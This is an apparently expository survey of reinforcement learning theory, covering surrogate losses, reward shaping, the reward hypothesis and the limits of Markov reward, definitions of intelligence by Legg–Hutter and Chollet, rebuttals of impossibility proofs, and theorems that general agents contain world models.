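Barto and Dietterich show what can go wrong when a model trained on fixed data has to act in a world that its actions change. Their example is a car that learns to steer from recordings of a human driver, which contain only the positions that a good driver gets into. A model that steers correctly in 99.99 per cent of those positions can still crash, because a small error can take the right wheels off the road, a position that no recording covers, and the next action may be worse.

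Barto and Dietterich conclude that supervised learning can't solve such a problem even with a perfect teacher. This is too strong if the teacher can ride along and correct the car wherever it goes, because the corrections are labels for the missing positions. But a difference remains in where the data come from. The examples would depend on how the car drives, so a new version of the model might need new corrections.

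A system that generates its own data can also find behaviour that no teacher would have recorded. Human experts changed how they played certain backgammon positions after studying TD-Gammon, a program trained by reinforcement learning.

### A loss that is right at only one point

Engineers call the loss in policy-gradient code, −r log π, a surrogate loss because it stands in for the objective. Its gradient matches the objective's at the current parameters, but the two have little else in common, as a simple case shows.

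Suppose a model gives answer A a probability p of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, and every answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 1 whatever the model does, so its slope is zero everywhere. If the trainer samples the answers in exactly these proportions and then holds them fixed, the surrogate loss is

$$L(p)=-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p)$$

Its slope is zero at p = 0.8, which is correct. The slope is −1.2 at p = 0.5 and about +1.1 at p = 0.9, although the true objective is still flat at both points.

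The value of the loss is equally misleading. If the trainer samples fresh answers as p changes, the average loss falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.06 at p = 0.99, which looks like steady progress even though the expected reward is 1 throughout.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online tutorial on reinforcement learning, warns that the loss has no connection to performance after the first step on a batch. For example, if a wrong answer has a weight of −0.25, its term in the loss is 0.25 ln π, which falls without limit as π approaches zero. More steps on the same batch can therefore lower the loss indefinitely while moving probability to answers that nobody has marked. OpenAI adds that performance usually collapses when this happens. PPO and GRPO limit each update to try to prevent this. A supervised loss still measures how well a model fits its training examples, though the model may fail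 on new ones.

### Labels and scores

Researchers call a label instructive feedback because it gives the right answer, and a reward evaluative feedback because it only scores the model's answer. The difference is largest before the model has learned anything.

A classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes might start by guessing uniformly. A single label is enough to raise the score of the right class and lower the other 999. If the classifier learns from rewards instead, it picks a class and receives only a 1 or a 0. It needs 1,000 tries on average to get its first success, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 all fail. Even if it never repeated a wrong guess for the same image, it would need about 500 tries. The label carries about 10 bits of information, while the reward for one random guess carries about 0.011 bits on average.

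This is consistent with the identity that the expected-reward gradient equals the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by the pass rate, here 0.001. The expected-reward gradient is an average over samples, and in every 1,000 samples, 999 contribute nothing and one contributes a full step. The gap narrows as the model improves, and at a pass rate of one half each pass/fail mark gives one full bit of information.

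Scores have a practical advantage over labels, because people can often judge a performance that they could not produce. Barto and Dietterich give master-level chess and the efficient control of a national power grid as examples. In such cases there may be no labels to copy.

### Exploration and delayed rewards

A person looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, but a learner can't tell which action is best without trying others, including worse ones. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing. A learner that tries each button once and then always presses the one that gave more will settle on the first button one time in five, and will never discover that the second gives 0.8 on average. To avoid this, it has to keep trying actions that look worse, which reduces its reward in the meantime.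 A supervised learner faces this trade-off only if it can influence which examples it receives.

Rewards may also arrive late. A chess program makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses, and the plain policy gradient weights every move by the same final result. OpenAI's tutorial describes a standard improvement that weights each action only by the rewards that follow it, since earlier rewards cancel out on average and only add noise. This doesn't help in chess, where the only reward comes after all the moves.

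Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents before answering. If all five attempts at a question fail, subtracting the average score leaves five zeros, and the model learns nothing from them. The method adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding useful documents. Suppose two attempts make no progress, two get halfway and one gets all the way. The average bonus is 0.1, and the best attempt scores 0.15 above that, so training makes that attempt more probable even though its answer was wrong.

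The bonus also changes the objective. Because it is capped at 0.25, a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, but an answer that scores 0.5 after a useless search ranks below one that scores 0.4 after a perfect search. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites a 1999 result that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it equals the change in some fixed function's value over the step, so that moving backwards loses as much reward as moving forwards gains. A runner who is rewarded for beating yesterday's time but not penalised for slowing down does best by alternating slow days with fast ones.

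### The reward hypothesis

The discussion so far has covered how a system learns from a given reward, but not which goals a reward can express. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because luck plays a part, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 30 per cent chance of one history and a 70 per cent chance of another. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the gamble over histories that it produces is always the better one. The preferences then have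 to satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | What rejecting it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or both are equally good | Incomparable goods, such as justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C never changes which is better | Limits on an average, such as a cap on average risk |
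| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities, such as safety before any saving of time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Steps whose worth depends on earlier ones, as in "never repeat your last move" |

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a utility exists, meaning a number for each history whose expected value ranks all gambles correctly. These four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step brings. But calculating that reward may require a complete memory of the past.

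The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues establishes that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, both depending only on the current step, such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here u is the utility, t is a step and h is the history that follows it. The empty history has a utility of zero. This kind of reward depends only on the most recent step. It is called a Markov reward and is standard in reinforcement learning.

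So the hypothesis holds only for goals that satisfy the axioms. Whether it covers "all goals" depends on whether preferences that break an axiom still count as goals.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with two states and two actions. The task is to choose a different action in each state, so the acceptable policies are to take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, or the reverse.

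Suppose the agent visits both states in turn whichever action it takes. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total discounted rewards that it collects on the left by always choosing action 1 or action 2 there, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same totals for the right. The acceptable policies are worth a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, and the unacceptable ones are worth a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Each pair adds up to the same amount:

$$(a_1+b_2)+(a_2+b_1)=(a_1+b_1)+(a_2+b_2)$$

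The two acceptable policies must earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must earn it too, because neither can earn more. Requiring only that both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones doesn't help, because the acceptable pair's total would then be larger.

This goal breaks the fifth axiom because the right choice of action on the right depends on what the agent did on the left, and a Markov reward can't take that into account. If the agent's state includes its previous action, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a change of action, and a Markov reward can then express the goal. A loss that applies to the whole policy can express it without changing the state, because the loss can be 0 for the two acceptable policies and 1 for the others. "Minimise some number" therefore covers more goals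 than "maximise the expected sum of a Markov reward".

Another of their counterexamples, which requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, is less troubling. No reward can distinguish two policies that behave identically in practice, and Bowling and colleagues don't count a preference between such policies as a goal.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need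 to know where the system will operate.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the negative results to three families of tasks: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate find that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in each family. This doesn't show how many of the tasks people care about are affected, because most mathematically possible tasks interest no one.

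### Circles, caps and frequencies

Transitivity seems hard to deny for one person, but it can fail for a group. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers three responses where two thirds of the pooled judgements favour the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Three raters with consistent rankings can produce this pattern if they rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of two thirds corresponds to a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would therefore add up to about 2.08, but if each response has a single reward, r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃ and r₃ − r₁ must add up to zero. A reward model trained on these comparisons has to misrepresent at least one of them.

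Independence fails when a goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose an animal can forage, which brings 10 units of food at a 10 per cent risk of death, or hide, which brings no food and no risk. Its goal is to gather as much food as possible while keeping the average risk at or below 5 per cent. Foraging breaks the limit, so hiding is better. If each option is mixed half and half with hiding, the foraging mixture brings an average of 5 units at a 5 per cent risk, which is allowed, and the other mixture still brings no food. The foraging mixture is therefore better, so mixing the same option into both choices has reversed the preference.

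No scalar reward makes foraging half the time the only best policy. The expected reward of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected rewards, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. A penalty of 100 units of food for each death would give both options a net value of zero. The coin toss would then be one of the best policies, but it would tie with foraging all the time.

Next-word prediction violates independence in the same way. Suppose "cup" and "mug" each follow a phrase half the time. A model that gives "cup" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1 both have an average cross-entropy of 1.20. If a fair coin toss determines which model writes the word, each word appears half the time, and the cross-entropy is 0.69. The mixture is better than either model, which could not happen if the goal were to maximise the expected value of a fixed reward for each word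 written. The conversions from cross-entropy to reward avoid this only because their rewards depend on the model's probabilities. The goal of pretraining is to match frequencies, which a fixed reward for sampled words can't express.

### Several objectives and the evolutionary critique

The researchers behind the reward-is-enough hypothesis argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that intelligent behaviour usually has to balance conflicting objectives, and they point out that some good compromises are not the best choice under any weighting.

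For example, a taxi might have three driving styles. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a compromise scores 4 for each. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme styles has a weighted average of at least 5, while the compromise has an average of 4. A passenger who judges a ride by its worse score would still choose the compromise.

This objection is sound for weighted sums, but a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. At the end of each ride, the designer can set the reward to the lower of the two scores, which gives each extreme style 0 and the compromise 4. The difficulty returns if the taxi company cares about the lower of its two averages over many rides. Choosing at random between the extreme styles then averages 5 on each score, which beats the compromise and either extreme alone. This preference violates independence, as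 the cap on risk does.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, which break continuity. If an accident loses a million points and a minute's delay loses one, the best policy will accept an extra accident risk of one in ten million to save a minute. A larger penalty lowers the risk it will accept but doesn't eliminate it. But in a task with a finite number of policies, a large enough penalty gives the right choice, because there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between policies.

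They also argue that keeping objectives separate helps a system adapt what it has learned. If passengers start to care more about comfort than speed, a system that recorded a score for each can quickly reweight them, while a system that received only the combined reward can't separate the two. This advantage holds even when a scalar could express the goal both before and after the change.

They also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, share their doubts about scalar reward but reject this argument. A fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and if the drives' importance varies with circumstances, the state can include them.

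Hamidi and Deacon base their own critique on two of the axioms, completeness and independence. They argue that completeness fails because no single scale ranks organisms that evolved in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. This is the weaker argument, because the axiom concerns comparisons within one set of preferences, not between organisms. They also describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or misses, but such a threshold does rank all outcomes, in two classes. Their argument about independence is stronger. Body temperature, acidity and other vital quantities have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep them within bounds rather than maximise them, and bounds on averages lead to the kind of reversal in the foraging example.

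Bowling and colleagues accept that human behaviour often departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but reply that how someone pursues a goal is different from what the goal is. This answers cases in which people make mistakes. It is less convincing when someone would still want a cap on risk after reflecting and seeing the reversal. For such cases, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to notice what they give up by writing a reward and to consider other ways of stating the goal. Those alternatives can be harder to compute with. Abel and Ho list strict priorities as more expressive than Markov reward but unsuited to dynamic programming, the standard technique for working out long-term value step by step.

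### When every behaviour is optimal

It can also be too easy to find a reward that fits a system's behaviour. For any fixed rule of behaviour, let the reward be 1 whenever a system does what the rule prescribes and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the rule then earns the maximum. A stopped clock that shows ten past four, for example, maximises the reward for showing ten past four. A reward that is the same for every action makes random behaviour optimal, along with all other behaviour. This is consistent with the two-state counterexample, because a reward can make any one policy optimal but can't always make a chosen set of policies optimal and exclude the rest.

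Saying that a system maximises some reward therefore rules nothing out. Bowling and colleagues see a related problem in defining goals by behaviour. If the goal is a particular policy, a system can achieve it by executing that policy, which leaves no problem that requires intelligence. They therefore define goals by outcomes, independently of any environment, so that the system has to find actions that lead to those outcomes.

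Describing a system as maximising a reward becomes informative when the reward is specified before anyone looks at the behaviour, is much simpler than a list of that behaviour, and predicts what the system will do in new conditions. If a robot vacuum cleaner always turns left at the sofa, saying that it maximises left turns at the sofa only repeats the observation. "It maximises the area of clean floor" is a better hypothesis because it could be wrong. It predicts that the robot will change its route if someone moves the sofa, and will go back if someone spills flour on a patch it has already cleaned.

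Psychologists test animals in a similar way. In the reward-devaluation experiments that Abel and Ho describe, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it represents the water as a goal. If it keeps going there, it is probably acting out of habit. The network from the first section behaved like the habitual rat. It kept choosing the left lever after the rewards had switched, although it had maximised the original reward perfectly.

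The reward used in training is a natural candidate for such a hypothesis because the designer wrote it down in advance, but it still needs testing. A model with a pass rate of 25 per cent doesn't maximise its training reward, even if training raised the rate from 1 per cent. A perfect score on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model maximises the reward, because a stored table of answers would earn the same score. Testing can distinguish the two explanations only with questions that the table doesn't contain.

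## Mathematical definitions and theorems about optimisation and intelligence

If new questions can show whether a system does more than repeat stored answers, one way to measure its intelligence is to test it on as many tasks as possible and add up the results. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turn this idea into a formula that scores every task by reward. Anyone who accepts their definition must accept that maximising reward has something to do with intelligence. Other researchers define intelligence differently, and a few claim to have proved that optimisation or learning from data can't produce it.

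### Intelligence as expected reward

Informally, Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so every extra bit halves the environment's weight.

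The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58.

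Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001, while an agent that earns 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three environments scores about 0.088. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations.

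In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that defining intelligence by reward favours greedy agents over patient ones. This is true if an observer scores each step separately, but Legg and Hutter add up all the rewards. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide or climb it. Resting for the first two steps earns 1/32 and then 1/64, about 0.05 in total. Climbing earns nothing on the first step, but sliding down earns 1/4 on the second, so the patient agent gets the higher score.

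Chen also objects that a high total may be due to luck. The formula reduces this problem by taking expected values over many environments, so an accidental success in one has little effect on the total. Chen's objection about comparing people with machines is harder to answer. A person may play a puzzle game for fun and ignore the score, so a low total doesn't show low ability unless the player wanted the points.

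Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that the formula is only asymptotically computable and that this makes a practical test difficult to build.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theoretical work uses the language of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter therefore call K nearly independent of the machine.

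But because K is an exponent in their formula, a translator of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This matters little when a system only predicts a sequence, because incoming data gradually correct a bad starting assumption, but a score that adds up rewards over environments has no such correction.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some environment gives no reward after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. They then choose a new machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On the new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while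 any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, ranks almost at the top on some machine.

Changing the machine inside the agent can be just as harmful. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, a set of starting beliefs under which any departure from a certain policy probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits, and the policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI will follow it and do worse than tossing a coin, even though it maximises expected reward perfectly by its own beliefs, because those beliefs are bad and it never tests them.

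Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, so requiring one does not yet solve the problem. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weights do not converge. Another option is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but that standard would still have to be chosen. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. However, their proofs use machines designed to produce bad results, and do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person is rated more intelligent than a chess computer.

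Some critics would change more than the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of simplicity. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that no claim about the intelligence of software alone can be objective, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He proposes describing agent and environment as one system and preferring the policy compatible with the most outcomes, instead of the one with the shortest description. This avoids Leike and Hutter's problem, but his results also depend on choices, namely a fixed vocabulary for describing the system and equal weight for every task in that vocabulary.

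### Intelligence as efficient learning

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, because they judge an agent only by what it does. Leike and Hutter prove that a table can score as close to AIXI as one likes when later rewards count for less. The table needs to store AIXI's actions only until the remaining rewards hardly matter.

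François Chollet, the researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test machines on unfamiliar tasks, draws the opposite conclusion. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a high score proves little, because a developer can "buy" skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or training. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. For a chosen set of tasks, his formula is in essence

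$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each task T, ω is the value an evaluator places on it and θ is the level of skill required. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to that level, and p is the probability of each one. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training. E, for experience, measures the relevant new information the system received. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution supplied by neither the initial system nor the simplest program that scores perfectly in training.

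Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, and both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second 0.8, their fractions are 2 and about 0.67. An examiner who saw only their test scores couldn't tell them apart. A table that contained every answer from the start would have a generalisation difficulty of zero, so its fraction would also be zero.

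Chollet also differs from Legg and Hutter on simplicity. In one of his examples, a program learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if greater than zero" is among the simplest that fit, but it fails on a third point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right. Chollet concludes that preparing for the unexpected can require information that looks useless during training.

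His formula also changes which part of a machine-learning system might be intelligent. He calls an algorithm that builds and trains game-playing networks an intelligent system, and the frozen network it produces a "skill program", the output of intelligence. This reverses the common view that gradient descent is mindless and only the trained model could be intelligent. A trained model can still count as the intelligent system if it acquires a new skill, for example by working out the rule of a puzzle from a few examples in its prompt. What it learned in earlier training then counts among its priors.

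The speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, find it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. But one of them doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it, because an expert who has stopped learning may still solve difficult problems. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, and he rejects a single absolute scale because the value of each task depends on who is judging. His formula relies on program lengths, so it has the same calculation problem as Legg and Hutter's.

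Legg and Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent maximises reward, and Chollet defines it by how much information a system needed to become skilled, whatever procedure it used. Neither definition rules out intelligence in a system produced by optimisation, so an argument that optimisation can't lead to intelligence needs a further premise.

### Does optimisation always erase old skills?

In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) looks for that premise in catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network trained on a new task to lose its skill at an old one. Engineers have found many ways to reduce forgetting, but Ibias claims to prove that it can't be eliminated, because any method that adjusts weights (parameters) to lower a loss must forget when it learns a different task. He concludes that such methods can't become true artificial cognition.

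The proof says that if two sets of weights solve two different problems, they must give different outputs on every input. Training on a new task changes the weights, so on this assumption it must also change all the old answers. But two functions can differ on some inputs and agree on others. A model with two weights is enough to show this:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Suppose both weights start at zero, and the first task is to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Training raises the first weight to 3. The second task is to answer 5 to the input (0, 1), with the squared error as the loss:

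$$L=(5-w_2)^2$$

The first weight does not appear in this loss, so its slope is zero and gradient descent never changes it. The second weight rises to 5. This moves the weights from (3, 0) to (3, 5), but the model still outputs 3 for the input (1, 0). This example meets all the conditions of Ibias's theorem, so the theorem is false.

Forgetting does occur when tasks share weights. If the second task is to answer 5 to the input (1, 1), gradient descent moves both weights equally, from (3, 0) to (4, 1), and the answer to (1, 0) changes from 3 to 4. The weights (3, 2) would solve both tasks, and training on both examples together would find them. The forgetting happens because training on the second task alone uses a loss that doesn't penalise changes to the old answer. Ibias acknowledges that mixing old examples into new training reduces forgetting, but argues that it can't avoid it.

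His definition also counts any change in an old answer as forgetting, even if further training corrects it from 2.9 to 3. A companion theorem, that optimisation always overfits (does worse on new data than on its training data), relies on the same faulty step. In the earlier apple example, the model learned a price of 3 francs per kilogram from a 2 kg bag. If apples do cost that, it also predicts the price of a 5 kg bag exactly, so it does not overfit.

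Ibias adds an experiment with a rival method called Unsupervised Cognition, which builds separate representations of its inputs instead of adjusting weights. It learned to classify breast-cancer data with 95.32 per cent accuracy, then diabetes data with 69.70 per cent. Learning the second dataset did not change its accuracy on the first, in either order. The method kept the two skills apart, but Ibias did not run an optimiser on the same sequence for comparison, and he calls the experiment limited in scope. He works at Avatar Cognition in Barcelona and declares no conflict of interest.

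Even a valid proof of forgetting would not settle whether learned optimisation is intelligence. A person who can't form lasting new memories may still reason well about a problem in front of them. Ibias would need a separate argument that intelligence requires learning tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which establish that all optimisation algorithms have the same average performance across all possible problems. An algorithm that beats another on some problems must therefore do worse on average on the rest. The theorems seem to conflict with any general notion of intelligence.

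Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes. Opening A and then B finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, and so does any other method that opens two different boxes. If all arrangements are equally likely, no such method is better than another.

If there is always exactly one prize and it is never in A, opening B and then C always finds it, while opening A and then B finds it only half the time. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, use this kind of restriction to answer the objection. Intelligence is useful only in worlds with regularities, because a completely random world offers nothing to learn. An algorithm can therefore outperform others on the problems that occur in regular worlds, though it will do worse on others.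 Legg and Hutter make a similar reply, since their formula gives simple environments more weight instead of averaging over all problems equally.

This reply leads to what Pfister and Jud describe as a dilemma. An algorithm that assumes more about its world can solve problems there more efficiently, but it suits fewer worlds and its assumptions are more likely to be wrong. The theorems therefore limit how general any intelligence can be. They apply equally to a person searching the three boxes, so they can't show that people have an intelligence that optimisers lack.

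### How hard it is to learn human behaviour from data

Another impossibility argument concerns the time needed for learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, including as many samples of human behaviour as the engineer wants. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves acceptably more often than chance. The paper proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient procedure can always do this. As situations become more complex, the time required soon exceeds any realistic amount.

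The result covers any method that learns from such samples, whether it minimises a loss or maximises a reward. Computer scientists already knew that it is hard to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. The proof shows that a fast way to learn human-like behaviour from any possible distribution of samples would also solve that problem.

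The proof's weak point is the phrase "any possible distribution". Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Human behaviour has particular patterns, and the artificial data that make the problem hard may look nothing like it. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and consider which patterns a given learning system picks up easily.

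Such a proof may imply little in practice. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that fitting even a three-unit neural network to arbitrary data is hard in this sense. Yet engineers train far larger networks every day, because their data are not the worst possible. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues also concerns how hard it is to find a suitable program, so it would have no bearing on whether such a program, if someone found one, was intelligent.

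### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent always sees the current state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Its goals can have up to n steps and include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at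 least 72 per cent of the time when the best possible rate is 80 per cent.

The proof shows how an observer can recover the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70 per cent of the time, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot the goal of pressing either a red or a green button and then pushing the door ten times. If the robot presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot's choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

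With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so the best choice is green. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so the best choice is red. The switch between 6 and 7 tells the observer that the door opens roughly 65 to 74 per cent of the time. The observer can repeat this for every action and state. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error is at most

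$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate knowledge. But for rare events, the limit can be larger than the probability itself. For P = 0.01, it is about 0.015 at 101 steps, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

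A second theorem shows that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need no world model in this sense. For example, a robot whose goal is to open a door on the next step only has to choose the action most likely to open it, and this choice doesn't reveal how likely any action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

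*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the model.

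When the theorem is extended to hidden states, an agent that sees nothing can still satisfy it, just as a blindfolded gambler can choose the better bet by knowing the odds. After the first choice, random movement is enough, because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the hidden world.

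These theorems apply however the agent was trained, so they don't support reward over loss. They also weaken Ibias's contrast between optimisation and world-modelling, because an optimiser that became good at enough long-term goals would have to acquire a world model.

### Does a recoverable world model amount to understanding?

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains the model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it has any deeper knowledge of its environment. Similarly, scientists can work out past rainfall from a tree's rings even though the tree doesn't use them to predict the weather.

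A lookup table would also pass the test. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. If an observer uses 50 goals to estimate each one, a table of 100,000 first actions would contain everything the observer needs. The table would hold information about the environment without calculating anything.

The theorem is nonetheless stronger than some similar-sounding older results. According to the good regulator theorem of 1970, anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every state. The actions of such a policy carry no information about which state the environment is in. Under their own theorem, the agent must have enough information to predict what each action will do.

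An agent can predict what will happen without knowing why. Suppose two lamps always light up together because one controls the other. An agent can learn exactly when both will be on without learning which lamp is in control, and Richens and colleagues point out that it can still achieve every goal in that environment. But if someone disconnects one lamp, the agent needs to know which lamp controls the other to predict whether the remaining one will still work. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

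If understanding means grasping how or why something is so and applying it in new cases, an agent that meets the conditions of both theorems has much of the information that understanding requires, but it might be unable to explain any of it. There is also a practical reason to doubt that a successful agent would be just a lookup table. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with their length that no physical memory could store an answer to each. An agent that handled all of them would have to work out many of its answers from something more compact, though its behaviour alone would not reveal how.

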